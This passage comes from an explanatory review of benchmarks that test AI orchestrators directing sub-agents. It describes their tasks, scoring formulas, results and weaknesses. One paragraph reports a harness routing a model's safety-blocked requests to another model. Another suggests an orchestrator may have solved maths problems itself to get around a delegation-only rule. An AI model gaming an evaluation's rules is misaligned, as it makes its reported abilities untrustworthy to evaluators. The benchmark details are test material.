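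These figures cover only the orchestrator's own tokens, because the sub-agents ran on local hardware. All the orchestrators had the same pool of sub-agents, but some used it much more than others, so they were not compared at equal budgets. Gemini 3.5 Flash started sub-agents or workflows 683 times and GPT-5.5 did so 383 times, and GPT-5.5's sub-agents processed about a third fewer tokens. At the list prices that Xiong and colleagues give for Gemma 4 31B, the sub-agents would have added less than $4 to either bill. With expensive sub-agents, the difference could be large enough to change which orchestrator is better value.

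The run records show three recurring mistakes. First, orchestrators trust the text next to an image or recording without checking the original. In a smart-home scenario, for example, one took a false humidity reading from a transcript. Second, they keep old answers after the files change. In a product-launch scenario, the orchestrator acknowledged a correction in conversation but never put it into the document it was supposed to deliver. Third, they give sub-agents access that the sub-agents don't use, and they don't complete any more rounds by doing so.

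The orchestrator itself made the mistakes with the transcript and the correction. A better sub-agent would not have helped, because nobody asked it to play the recording and the orchestrator forgot to update the document. This is some reason to think that the completion rate measures the orchestrator's leadership and not just the quality of the sub-agents. Long scenarios leave many chances for such mistakes, and orchestrators almost never got every round of a scenario right.

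Part of Fable 5's leading score came from another model. Its safety filters blocked 124 requests, mostly in one computer-security scenario, and the harness passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. An unrelated software fault then stalled that scenario, so Xiong and colleagues reran it with Opus 4.8 alone, which completed one of six rounds. Fable 5 could hardly have scored much lower on those rounds, so the substitution probably doesn't explain its lead.

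### SwarmBench's tasks and results

Gao and colleagues took a stricter approach to the orchestrator's own work. As described earlier, their orchestrators can't use tools or answer directly, and part of each task's context is hidden from them. SwarmBench has eight tasks with 50 examples each, grouped by the part of the job that they test most:

- **Decomposition:** downloading the right files from a simulated website full of drafts and duplicates, answering questions about more than 24 documents, and solving competition mathematics problems.
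- **Delegation:** reviewing a scientific paper from several perspectives, finding the cause of a software failure, and a treasure hunt.
- **Aggregation:** writing a long survey article, and filling in a table from web searches.

Of these tests, the treasure hunt best isolates the skill of directing others. The orchestrator can't move from its base on a nine-by-nine map, and it can't see most of the map. It has to create scouts to explore, collect keys and open chests, and carriers to bring the opened chests back. Its score is the share of the total chest value that reaches the base, so a chest that is opened but not brought back adds nothing.

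The pool contains six small or inexpensive models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B, GLM-4.5-Air and Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash. Gao and colleagues wrote a description of each from public information, and the orchestrator uses these descriptions to pick a model for every sub-agent it creates. Orchestrators with the same pool may therefore end up with different sub-agents, and the benchmark partly tests how well they choose models.

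GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 50.5, and Qwen3-30B had the lowest, 25.2. Working alone, the six pool models averaged between 17.9 and 24.4. The table shows how much the averages depend on two of the tasks.

| Orchestrator | Mathematics | File download | Average of the other six tasks | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 38.9 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 37.8 | 43.5 |
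| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0 | 67.1 | 32.3 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.0 | 79.5 | 31.3 | 40.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 31.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.5 | 55.9 | 30.0 | 38.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 28.6 | 35.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.1 | 36.5 | 28.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 21.7 | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, working alone | 20.0 | 45.7 | 21.6 | 24.4 |

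GPT-5.4 did best on six of the eight tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on paper reviews and long articles. But GPT-5.4's seven-point lead in the average comes almost entirely from mathematics and file download. It leads Sonnet 4.6 by only about one point over the other six tasks together. Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5 is more than seven points behind GLM-5.1 on the full average but less than one point behind on those six tasks.

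Two tasks hardly affect the ranking because every orchestrator did badly on them. None scored above 10.0 on software failures or above 10.3 in the treasure hunt. On these tasks, failures caused by the sub-agents' weaknesses may hide differences between orchestrators.

A team with a poor orchestrator can do worse than any of its members would alone. In the file-download task, Qwen3-30B scored 21.7 as orchestrator, while every model in its pool scored at least 33.5 alone. Most of the other orchestrators scored considerably higher with these models than the models did alone.

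Gao and colleagues counted the cost of both the orchestrator and the sub-agents, so their figures include expenses that ClawArena-Team leaves out. Higher spending tended to go with better results in mathematics and file download, but not reliably in the other tasks. Qwen3-30B often cost more in total than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and still did worse, so a cheap orchestrator can evidently become expensive by causing extra work.

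### Working in parallel

SwarmBench also measures how orchestrators use parallel work. The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at once:

Parallelism rate = Σ nₖ Δtₖ / Σ Δtₖ

Here nₖ is the number of sub-agents running during a stretch of time *k*, and Δtₖ is the length of that stretch. Only stretches with at least one running sub-agent count. The parallelism gain compares the time that all the work would take one step after another with the time that the task really took:

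Parallelism gain = (T_model + T_tool) / T_wall

T_model and T_tool are the total durations of all model calls and all tool calls, and T_wall is the time from start to finish.

Suppose five sub-agents work side by side for two minutes, and the orchestrator then spends eight minutes putting their reports together. The parallelism rate is 5, because the orchestrator's eight minutes don't count. The calls add up to 5 × 2 + 8 = 18 minutes and the task takes ten, so the gain is only 1.8. Running many sub-agents at once saves little time if most of the task happens before or after they run.

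The measured results also show that a higher parallelism rate doesn't always bring a higher gain. Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, but its gain was no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the time saved depends on how well the orchestrator arranges the work, including whether it avoids waiting and repetition.

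The formula supports the point about waiting but not the one about repetition. If two sub-agents run the same ten-minute search at the same time, the calls add up to 20 minutes and the task takes ten, so the gain is 2, even though one sub-agent would have finished just as quickly. An orchestrator that duplicates work can therefore look efficient on this measure, and total cost is a better way to detect the duplication.

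### Judged scores for the three parts of the job

To see where orchestrators go wrong, Gao and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and grade the orchestrator's decomposition, delegation and aggregation from 0 to 100. They told the model to ignore whether the final answer was right. The delegation grade, for example, depended on whether the sub-agents had specific roles that didn't overlap, a sensible choice of model for each, and concrete briefs with limited scope.

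Models scored lowest on aggregation overall, and the weaker models lost the most there. Current models seem better at handing out work than at combining the results into one sound answer. GPT-5.4 got the highest and most consistent grades. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B followed, with Sonnet 4.6 more even across the three parts and Qwen3.5-397B stronger in decomposition and delegation.

The grades also varied by task roughly as expected from how the tasks were grouped. Decomposition was weakest in mathematics, file download and questions about many documents; delegation was harder in the reviews, the software failures and the treasure hunt; and aggregation dropped most in long articles and web searches. This is a useful check on the benchmark's design, because a task meant to test aggregation would be of little use if orchestrators failed it for some other reason.

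The judge's grades are good enough to find broad patterns, but not to rank two models that are a few points apart. A human annotator graded 50 runs of each task, and those grades correlated with the judge's at 0.79 for decomposition, 0.77 for delegation and 0.73 for aggregation. The record shows parts of delegation directly, such as the briefs and the choice of models, but the judge has to infer much of the decomposition and aggregation from what the orchestrator does next. The judge can also see how a run ended, and a bad ending may lower its grades for everything before it, whatever its instructions.

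### Why did Qwen3-30B do so well at mathematics?

Qwen3-30B came last overall and last or joint last in seven of the eight tasks. In the eighth, mathematics, it scored 69.0, beating Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60.0) and trailing only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The sub-agents scored between 10.3 and 31.6 on the same problems when working alone, so their own ability can't account for Qwen3-30B's score.

The most likely explanation is that Qwen3-30B, which Gao and colleagues used in the version that reasons at length before acting, solved many of the problems itself. They rate mathematics as the task in which the orchestrator sees the most of the problem. A competition problem fits in a paragraph, and a model needs no tools to reason about it. Their rules don't let an orchestrator submit an answer without using sub-agents, but it can still work out the solution and write it into a brief, so that the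 sub-agent only has to confirm it.

The judge's grades fit this explanation. The judge graded decomposition lower in mathematics than in any other task, yet every orchestrator scored higher in mathematics than any pool model did alone. If good decomposition had produced those gains, its grades should have been higher.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-30B picked the right sub-agents for mathematics more often than Sonnet 4.6 did. Chance may also have contributed, since a nine-point gap is only four or five problems out of 50. When Gao and colleagues repeated some runs five times with two other orchestrators, the scores barely moved, but a different set of problems could still have changed the ranking. The simplest test would be to give Qwen3-30B the same problems without any sub-agents. If it scored close to 69 alone, its SwarmBench result would be almost no evidence of how well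 it orchestrates.

The problem also extends to the overall average, where mathematics supplies about two-fifths of GPT-5.4's lead over Sonnet 4.6. Part of that contribution could come from GPT-5.4's solo ability.

### What the two benchmarks hold constant

ClawArena-Team controls the sub-agents more tightly than SwarmBench does. It gives every orchestrator the same text, vision and audio models to use as sub-agents. In SwarmBench, an orchestrator with better information about the six available models can pick better ones. Choosing models is a legitimate part of delegation, but it means the benchmark measures knowledge of particular products along with skill at leading. GPT-5.4 did better when Gao and colleagues gave it notes on how each model had performed in earlier runs.

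SwarmBench controls the orchestrator's own contribution more tightly than ClawArena-Team does, at least outside mathematics. A ClawArena-Team orchestrator can read, write and run code in much of the workspace, so a model that is good at this will complete more rounds even if it coordinates its sub-agents no better. Hiding files from the orchestrator prevents this more reliably than rules do, because an orchestrator can't work out what somebody said in a recording it can't hear. A short mathematics problem, however, contains everything a strong model needs to solve it alone.

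Both benchmarks make delegation compulsory, so neither tests whether an orchestrator works alone when it should. Ding and colleagues criticize ClawArena-Team for not assessing whether delegating was sensible or brought any benefit. An orchestrator could do well on both benchmarks even if it annoyed users in practice by starting sub-agents for every trivial request.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the only orchestrators that appear in both ClawArena-Team and SwarmBench. GPT-5.4 did better in both, completing 63.2% of the rounds in ClawArena-Team to Claude's 61.6%, and averaging 50.5 in SwarmBench to Claude's 43.5. This agreement is mildly encouraging because the two sub-agent pools have no model in common. But the difference in ClawArena-Team is only four rounds, and two orchestrators are too few to show that the benchmarks measure the same thing.

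The most important limit is that the results may depend on how strong the pool of sub-agents is. A sub-agent as capable as Fable 5 might notice unprompted that a transcript contradicts a recording, but it would not remind the orchestrator to update a document, so some differences between orchestrators would remain. A weak pool also limits what any orchestrator can achieve. Xiong and colleagues deliberately kept rounds in which the small audio model misses an important spoken figure. The orchestrator can't hear the figure either, so it can at best notice a gap and ask again.

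The models in both pools are weaker than most of the orchestrators leading them, so the scores apply best to systems in which a strong model directs cheap sub-agents. They are less informative about teams of equals, such as the all-Opus team in Anthropic's experiment. Neither group repeated its benchmark with a second pool, so nobody knows how much the choice of pool changes the comparison between orchestrators. Gao and colleagues add that eight tasks and a single framework may not represent other kinds of teamwork, and that their judge may be biased.

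The results are also getting old. Neither paper includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or Qwen3.8-Max. Ding and colleagues tested all of these except Claude Fable 5.2 as orchestrators, but they calculated the cost of each run at a single model's prices, which suggests that the sub-agents ran the same model as the orchestrator. If so, the pool of sub-agents was not fixed, and a better score could come from better sub-agents.

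## Scoring the plan without running the sub-agents

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in July, scores a model's plan for coordinating sub-agents without running them. The model is given a set of subtasks and the dependencies between them, and decides which sub-agent does each subtask and what information passes from one sub-agent to another. A simulator with fixed rules then calculates how good the final result would be, how long the work would take and how many tokens it would use. Because the subtasks are never carried out, the model can't raise its score by doing the sub-agents' work itself.

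Because the sub-agents never run, weak ones can't lower a good plan's score, as they can in a fixed-pool test. Simulation also uses far fewer tokens than a real run. On MultiAgentBench, an existing set of tasks for agent teams, it took about 5,000 tokens per task, compared with 383,000 for a real run.

The same plan always gets the same score, so the only randomness in the score comes from the model writing the plan. Ren and colleagues asked for one plan per problem and allowed one attempt to repair an invalid plan. If the plan was still invalid, it scored zero.

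### What the model receives and decides

The problems start from real questions about company finances, data-science code, scientific papers and databases. A language model expands each question into a directed acyclic graph, a loop-free diagram in which an arrow from one subtask to another means the second needs the first one's output. The main test uses 240 graphs, each with about 10, 20, 50 or 100 subtasks.

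Every subtask has a fixed duration and fixed token counts for its input, its work and its output. It also has a label (robust, balanced or fragile) for how well its output withstands shortening. The model receives all of this, along with a context limit for each agent (between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens) and a maximum of 100 agents.

The plan has two parts. The first assigns every subtask to an agent. The second sets the share of the output to pass along each arrow between two different agents, from just above 0 to 1. The model writes a short script of rules instead of listing every assignment, and a program expands the rules into a full plan. For example, a script might spread all analysis subtasks over two workers, give the synthesis to a third agent, and send that agent 80% of each analysis.

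### How the simulator works

The simulator goes through the subtasks in an order that respects the arrows. For each subtask *v*, it first finds the start time:

s_v = max(c_a, latest finish time among the subtasks that *v* needs)

Here c_a is the time when the assigned agent *a* becomes free. Two subtasks can therefore overlap only if different agents do them and neither depends on the other.

Next, the simulator determines which inputs the agent has. An output that the same agent produced earlier is available in full and uses no extra tokens. An output from another agent is available only if the plan includes the transfer, which uses as many tokens as it carries. If the plan omits a transfer that subtask *v* needs, the subtask still runs, but the simulator multiplies the quality of that input by a penalty factor λ, which Ren and colleagues set at 0.5.

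Everything an agent stores counts toward its context limit. When the agent exceeds the limit, the simulator compresses stored outputs until they fit, preferring large and robust ones. Keeping a fraction *e* of an output multiplies its quality by e^γ, where γ is 0.35 for robust outputs, 0.85 for balanced ones and 1.25 for fragile ones. For example, keeping 60% of an output multiplies its quality by 0.84, 0.65 or 0.53, respectively. The same rule applies when the plan shortens an output before a transfer.

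The quality of *v* is the geometric mean of the quality of its *k* inputs, further reduced if *v*'s own result is compressed:

q_v = (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k)^(1/k)

A subtask with no inputs starts at full quality. Because of the geometric mean, an omitted transfer lowers quality more when a subtask has fewer inputs. Omitting one of two inputs lowers the quality to 0.71, while omitting one of ten lowers it only to 0.93, even if the missing input mattered most. Losses also carry forward, so three omitted transfers in a row along a simple chain leave a quality of 0.125.

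The last step is to compute the score. *Q* is the quality of the final result, *M* is the total time and *T* is the total number of tokens. *C* is the duration of the longest chain of dependent subtasks, and no team can finish faster than this, however many agents it has. T_single is the number of tokens that one agent would use for the whole job.

Score = [Q + min(1, C/M) + min(1, T_single/T)] / 3

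### An example with three subtasks

Suppose A and B are two pieces of research and C is a report that needs both. Each of the three tasks takes 10 minutes and 10,000 tokens, and everything fits into every agent's context. The longest chain is A then C (or B then C), so *C* in the formula is 20 minutes. In the two-agent plans, the first agent does A and C while the second does B. Transferring B's full output takes 3,000 tokens.

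| Plan | Quality | Time efficiency | Token efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 1 | 20/30 = 0.667 | 1 | 0.889 |
| Two agents, with the transfer | 1 | 20/20 = 1 | 30,000/33,000 = 0.909 | 0.970 |
| Two agents, transfer forgotten | √(1 × 0.5) = 0.707 | 20/20 = 1 | 1 | 0.902 |

The second plan scores highest, as it should. But the third plan, in which the agent writes the report without half of the research, scores higher than the single agent that had all of it. The average gives speed and quality equal weight, so the 0.333 gained on time by finishing ten minutes sooner outweighs the 0.293 lost on quality. Forgetting the transfer also improves token efficiency, because it saves 3,000 tokens.

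These figures leave out some small overhead. The simulator adds 1,200 tokens and two units of time for each agent that starts, and at least one unit of time for each transfer. If a unit is a minute, the three scores become about 0.875, 0.917 and 0.860, and the forgetful team scores just below the single agent. The overhead can therefore change the order of the first and third plans, but not the rate at which the score trades speed for quality.

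Multiplying the three parts instead of averaging them wouldn't solve this. In the simple version, the forgetful team would outscore the single agent, 0.707 to 0.667. A tester who cares mainly about the result would do better to set a minimum quality and compare speed and cost only among plans that reach it.

The same thing happens in the real results. On graphs of 100 subtasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro omitted 7.6 transfers per plan and Claude Opus 4.8 omitted 0.75. Opus 4.8's plans had higher quality (0.639 against 0.609), but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher overall (0.547 against 0.544) because its plans were faster and used fewer tokens. Ren and colleagues warn against reading the score as a quality ranking, and they publish its three parts separately.

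### What happens as the graphs grow

Ren and colleagues tested nine models. In the table, transfer coverage is the share of necessary transfers that a plan includes. The last two columns show how closely coverage and the number of agents were associated with quality.

| Subtasks | Best model | Best and worst score | Omitted transfers per plan, by model | Correlation of coverage with quality | Correlation of agent count with quality |
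|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | GPT-5.5 | 0.810, 0.761 | 0.00 to 0.43 | 0.952 | 0.468 |
| 20 | GLM-5.1 | 0.746, 0.586 | 0.07 to 3.60 | 0.807 | 0.720 |
| 50 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.644, 0.548 | 0.00 to 9.18 | 0.829 | 0.470 |
| 100 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.573, 0.485 | 0.07 to 22.70 | 0.614 | −0.021 |

A different model leads at every size, but the leads are too small to show that each model specializes in graphs of a certain size. The leader is never more than 0.010 ahead of the runner-up, and at 50 subtasks it is 0.002 ahead. The margins are just as small when Ren and colleagues sort the problems by subject, between 0.0007 and 0.0052. When they resampled 60 problems at a time to check how stable one model's average was, it varied with a standard deviation of up to about 0.02. Comparisons between models vary less than that because all the models had the same problems, but probably still too much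 to separate the top two.

The differences in omitted transfers are much larger. On graphs of 100 subtasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini both used about 63 agents, but Gemini omitted 0.07 transfers per plan and had a quality of 0.690, while Doubao omitted 22.7 and had a quality of 0.443. At that size, the number of agents had essentially no relation to quality.

To find out how much of the quality gap between Gemini and Doubao came from forgotten transfers, Ren and colleagues replayed the same plans and had the simulator fill in every missing transfer. The gap shrank from 0.247 to 0.035, and it vanished when compression also caused no loss of quality. Judged by quality, then, the two models assigned the subtasks almost equally well. They would have had nearly equal quality in a harness that automatically forwarded each output to whichever agent needed it.

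More omissions don't always mean a lower score. Among the 100-subtask graphs, those with the least room for parallel work had 23.5 omitted transfers per plan, and those with the most room had 1.8. The first group still had a higher average score, 0.585 against 0.494, mainly because its plans came closer to the shortest possible time.

Three models also planned much larger graphs, with ten problems at each size. At 500 subtasks, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each included 98.1% of the necessary transfers. At 1,000 subtasks, Opus 4.8 included 44.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 39.8%, so each of their plans was missing about 900. Gemini 3.1 Pro still included all the necessary transfers.

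Ren and colleagues explain the collapse as coordination failures that accumulate as dependencies and transfers multiply, but the sudden drop may have a simpler cause. The models write rules that cover whole groups of subtasks, so one gap in the rules can lose hundreds of transfers at once, and one broad enough rule can secure them all. If so, the test at 1,000 subtasks partly measures how carefully a model writes a script in an unfamiliar format. That skill is useful for an orchestrator that manages hundreds of sub-agents through code, but failing at it isn't the same as losing track of 900 separate pieces of information.

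### One agent or several

Ren and colleagues also compared teams with a single agent on 50 graphs at four context limits. The team figures are averages over plans by six models.

| Context limit per agent (tokens) | Quality, one agent | Quality, team | Score, one agent | Score, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.423 | 0.725 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.684 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
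| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.682 | 0.693 |

When the context is small, a single agent has to compress its earlier results repeatedly, while a team can spread them over many memories. A large context mostly removes the single agent's need to compress, but the team still loses information when its agents pass it to each other.

Even the team's tiny advantage in average quality at 128,000 tokens is misleading. The team did worse than the single agent in 82% of model-problem pairs, and the single agent did better on the smaller graphs. The team's average is higher only because of the graphs with 100 subtasks, where its quality was 0.362 higher and the single agent still compressed its memory 240 times on average.

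Adding agents also stopped helping fairly soon. Raising the maximum from 16 to 64 more than doubled the number of agents in the plans but hardly changed the scores.

These results follow from the simulator's rules, which make memory the main reason to have a team. They show what a good plan looks like if those rules are right. Only experiments with running agents can show whether real teams follow the same pattern.

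### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Ren and colleagues had six models carry out MultiAgentBench tasks in Claude Code and compared the quality of the results with the simulated scores. The correlation was 0.816, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlations were also positive when they used three other agent frameworks.

With only six models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation from about 0.01 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be nearly perfect or almost absent. The correlation rises to 0.949 without GLM-5.1 and falls to 0.421 without Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, so much of the agreement comes from Doubao doing badly in both tests. The simulator can probably tell a poor orchestrator from a good one, but there is little evidence that it can rank several good ones.

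The correlation could have another cause. The real score depends on both the plan and how well the subtasks were done. If each model did its own subtasks, a generally stronger model would tend to plan better and do the subtasks better, so the two scores would rise together even if the simulator's rules were wrong.

The other two parts of the score, simulated time and simulated token use, did not predict real time and token use. The correlations were −0.264 for time and −0.607 for tokens. Ren and colleagues reply that real time and token use depend on the framework. Models that were slow in Claude Code were not especially slow in SWE-mini, another coding framework (the correlation was −0.104), so no simulator could predict time in both. They say the fixed time and token values in the graphs test how a model balances quality against efficiency, and that the time and token figures should serve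 as diagnostics.

This is a reasonable defense of giving every plan the same artificial prices, but it supports the overall score less well. Two-thirds of that score depends on prices that don't match what users pay, and the leading models' scores are close enough that those prices can determine their order.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether the models behaved similarly in simulation and in real runs. The number of sub-agents a model planned to use matched very well, with a correlation of 0.973. Missing information, which drives most of the differences in the benchmark, matched worst, at 0.664. This may be partly because they detected information transfers in real runs by looking for keywords from one sub-agent's output in a later sub-agent's prompt, which misses paraphrases.

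A small experiment gives better evidence that the omitted transfers matter. Ren and colleagues took plans for 20 MultiAgentBench tasks, used the simulator to choose one transfer to add to each, and ran both versions with the same model doing the work. The average real score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. Only the added transfer differed between versions, so general ability can't explain the gain. But a randomly chosen transfer might also have helped, and they don't report testing one.

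The penalty for an omitted transfer is harder to justify. Ren and colleagues tried five values of λ on the plans for 100 subtasks. The gap in quality between Gemini and Doubao was 0.011 with no penalty (λ = 1) and 0.341 with the harshest (λ = 0). They chose 0.5 because it clearly penalizes omissions while keeping the models' scores distinguishable. They did not base the choice on a measurement of how much a missing input harms a real sub-agent's work, which must vary a lot. A sub-agent might find a missing share price in seconds, while one that never receives the user's main requirement may produce something useless.

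A trained model can also rate an orchestrator's decisions without running the sub-agents. In *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Tsang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model on pairs of better and worse orchestrations from earlier runs. Such a model can learn from these pairs which mistakes matter, but its ratings are harder to inspect than those from fixed rules.

### What the supplied graph leaves out

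The graph fixes how the problem is split before the tested model sees it. The test therefore can't detect an orchestrator that splits work badly, or that splits a question one agent could answer directly. It also gives no credit for improving a bad split, and some of the graphs are bad. In a check of 70 graphs, judge models rejected 24, often because of repeated or needlessly small subtasks. One graph split a database question about crimes in a single year into many near-identical steps. A sensible orchestrator would merge them, but in this test it can only choose which agent does each one.

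The plan also contains no briefs. A transfer in the simulator moves a share of an output from one agent to another, and a vague or misleading instruction has no effect on quality. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests briefs, also without running sub-agents, by checking whether each one contains the information its recipient needs and nothing meant for others. On average, 33 models got this entirely right only 17.2% of the time.

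OrchBench also doesn't test whether the orchestrator checks its sub-agents' work. Every simulated subtask succeeds, and only lost information can lower quality. No sub-agent invents a figure or stops halfway, so the orchestrator never has to notice a bad report or change its plan. The two recurring mistakes that kept orchestrators from completing rounds in ClawArena-Team, trusting a false transcript and keeping an outdated answer, cannot occur in OrchBench. It therefore covers only one part of delegation, deciding which sub-agent does each subtask and whose results it needs.

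### Comparing a plan with a reference plan

In *OrchestrationBench*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) let the model break down each task itself and compare its plan with one that human annotators wrote. They work at Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and their tasks resemble requests to a consumer assistant. The tasks cover 17 areas, such as travel, shopping and banking, with nearly 100 simulated tools. The English version has 219 conversations with 317 points at which the model has to plan, and the Korean version is about the same size.

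In one example, a user wants a flight to Seoul, a hotel near a conference center, and the itinerary sent to colleagues. The reference plan has three workflows. A travel agent books the flight in the first and the hotel in the second, and the two can run in parallel. A calendar agent shares the itinerary in the third, which has to wait for both. If the user changes a request later in the conversation, the model has to revise the plan and keep the parts that still apply.

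The planning score is 1 minus the graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's plan into the reference plan, scaled from 0 to 1. Choosing the wrong sub-agent counts four times as much as giving a step the wrong status, such as "pending" instead of "paused". Ahn and colleagues acknowledge they chose this weighting by intuition.

They score tool use separately, for example by checking whether a model acting as a sub-agent picks the right function and fills in the right values. Each model gets the correct conversation up to that point, so its own bad plan can't lower its tool score. The table shows the range over 16 models and the range without EXAONE 4.0, a Korean open model with exceptionally low planning scores.

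| Language and models | Planning | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| English, all 16 | 0.057 to 0.850 | 0.534 to 0.885 |
| English, without EXAONE | 0.462 to 0.850 | 0.752 to 0.885 |
| Korean, all 16 | 0.118 to 0.828 | 0.755 to 0.898 |
| Korean, without EXAONE | 0.451 to 0.828 | 0.784 to 0.898 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that models differ much more in planning than in calling functions. Even without EXAONE, the standard deviation of the English planning scores is nearly three times that of the function-calling scores. The rankings also differ, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the best planner in both languages and Claude Sonnet 4 the best at calling functions. A developer who chose an orchestrator by its function-calling score could therefore pick a weaker planner.

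But the scoring exaggerates the contrast. A plan that fails completely, for instance because the software can't read it, counts as zero in the planning score, so differences in that score partly reflect how often models produce valid output. The function-calling score covers only calls that went through. EXAONE's English planning score of 0.057 comes mostly from failed plans. Among the plans it completed, it scored 0.678 for structure and 0.726 for the individual steps, close to several other models. Excluding failed plans for every model, all except GPT-4.1 nano score between 0.678 and 0.814 for structure in English.

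Ahn and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between planning and function calling across the English results. EXAONE inflates that figure because it did badly at both, but without it the published scores still give a correlation of about 0.67.

Grading against a reference plan can penalize a different plan that is just as good, a weakness that a simulator doesn't share. Ahn and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding ambiguous requests and those with several solutions. This makes the grading fairer but removes many of the situations in which an orchestrator needs judgement. Some of the remaining choices are matters of convention, such as whether to put two steps into one workflow or separate them. GPT-5, which ran at low reasoning effort like the other reasoning models, scored 0.583 for planning in English, below the small Qwen3-8B at 0.675. Its score may reflect failed output or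 departures from the expected format as much as poor planning.

Each turn also begins as if every earlier one had gone well. In a real conversation, an early mistake would spoil later steps, and Ahn and colleagues expect lower success rates there. All the models in their published results date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is little help in choosing an orchestrator now.

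## Scoring individual delegation decisions from the record of a run

An evaluator can also let the whole team run, keep the record, and then grade each delegation on whether the orchestrator had a good reason to hand over that part and whether it picked the right model. DecisionBench, a benchmark from May 2026, does this in the most detail. Its main result makes such grades harder to rely on, because orchestrators picked sub-agents much better in some conditions than in others, but their final scores were the same.

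### How DecisionBench works

The benchmark uses 11 models from seven vendors. Each model takes a turn as orchestrator and can call on the other ten, its peers. The pool of peers is therefore almost the same for every orchestrator, but the strongest model is missing from its own pool.

The tasks come from three existing suites: 133 from GAIA, 132 from τ-bench (simulated customer service for an airline and a shop) and 160 from BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns. The orchestrator can do all the work itself or delegate by naming a peer and writing a brief. The peer sees only that brief and its own standing instructions, and sends back one answer.

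Before the main test, each model did a separate set of tasks. A program with fixed rules labelled the steps with one of seven skills, such as calculation, finding information or calling tools in the right format. This gave every model a pass rate for each skill it had used. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, passed 27 of 34 tasks that involved calculation.

The five conditions differ in what the orchestrator learns about its peers, and how.

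| Condition | Advice on when to delegate | Can look up peer profiles | Peer descriptions already in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | No | No | None |
| Look-up only | Yes | Yes | None |
| Reputation | Yes | Yes | A person's summary of public claims, including vendors' own |
| Pass rates | Yes | Yes | Each peer's results by skill |
| Judges' opinions | Yes | Yes | Two language models' comments on each peer's earlier work |

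With 11 orchestrators, 425 tasks and five conditions, that makes 23,375 task runs. Each combination ran once.

### The four measures

The delegation rate is the number of calls to peers divided by the number of tasks.

Fidelity@k measures the choice of peer. For each delegation, the software finds the skill label that occurs most often in the run up to that point and ranks the ten peers by their earlier pass rates at that skill. Then

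Fidelity@k = delegations to one of the k top-ranked peers / all scored delegations

Suppose an orchestrator has mostly been calculating when it calls Claude Opus 4.7, which passed 27 of 34, and that one other peer passed 29 of 34 and the rest passed fewer than 27. Opus 4.7 ranks second, so the call is a miss for fidelity@1 and a hit for fidelity@3. If the orchestrator makes ten such calls, three to the top peer, five to Opus 4.7 and two to the sixth-ranked peer, its fidelity@1 is 30% and its fidelity@3 is 80%. Choosing at random would give 10% and 30%.

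A miss is not always a mistake. In this example, the top two peers are only two tasks apart, while the margin of error on a pass rate from 34 tasks is about 14 percentage points either way. Fidelity also ignores price, so picking a much cheaper peer that is nearly as good would count against an orchestrator, even though every orchestrator is told in its prompt that cost matters.

Same-vendor preference compares how often an orchestrator calls models from its own vendor with how often it would do so by chance. If the vendor has *k* models in a pool of *N*, the chance rate is

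(k − 1) / (N − 1)

because the orchestrator can't call itself. OpenAI has two models in the pool, so for GPT-5.5 the rate is (2 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 10%. Three of the vendors have only one model each, which makes the chance rate zero and the comparison meaningless for them.

The delegation ceiling estimates the score that ideal delegation would achieve. Each task in the runs without peer information is treated as if the orchestrator had given all of it to the peer with the best earlier pass rate at the task's main skill, and that pass rate becomes the task's score. The gap between the average of these scores and the actual score is supposed to be the room for improvement.

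### Better choices, same scores

The last three columns give task scores out of 100, averaged over the 11 orchestrators.

| Condition | Delegations per GAIA task | Scored delegations | Fidelity@1 | GAIA | τ-bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.41 | 339 | 14.2% | 40.7 | 69.5 | 53.6 |
| Reputation | 0.28 | 227 | 7.5% | 39.5 | 69.6 | 53.1 |
| Pass rates | 0.31 | 250 | 20.8% | 40.3 | 67.2 | 53.3 |
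| Judges' opinions | 0.29 | 233 | 15.5% | 39.3 | 69.2 | 52.9 |
| Look-up only | 0.19 | 122 | 29.5% | 40.8 | 69.4 | 53.9 |

Fidelity@1 varies by a factor of four, but a regression over all the runs shows no significant difference in task scores between any informed condition and the uninformed one.

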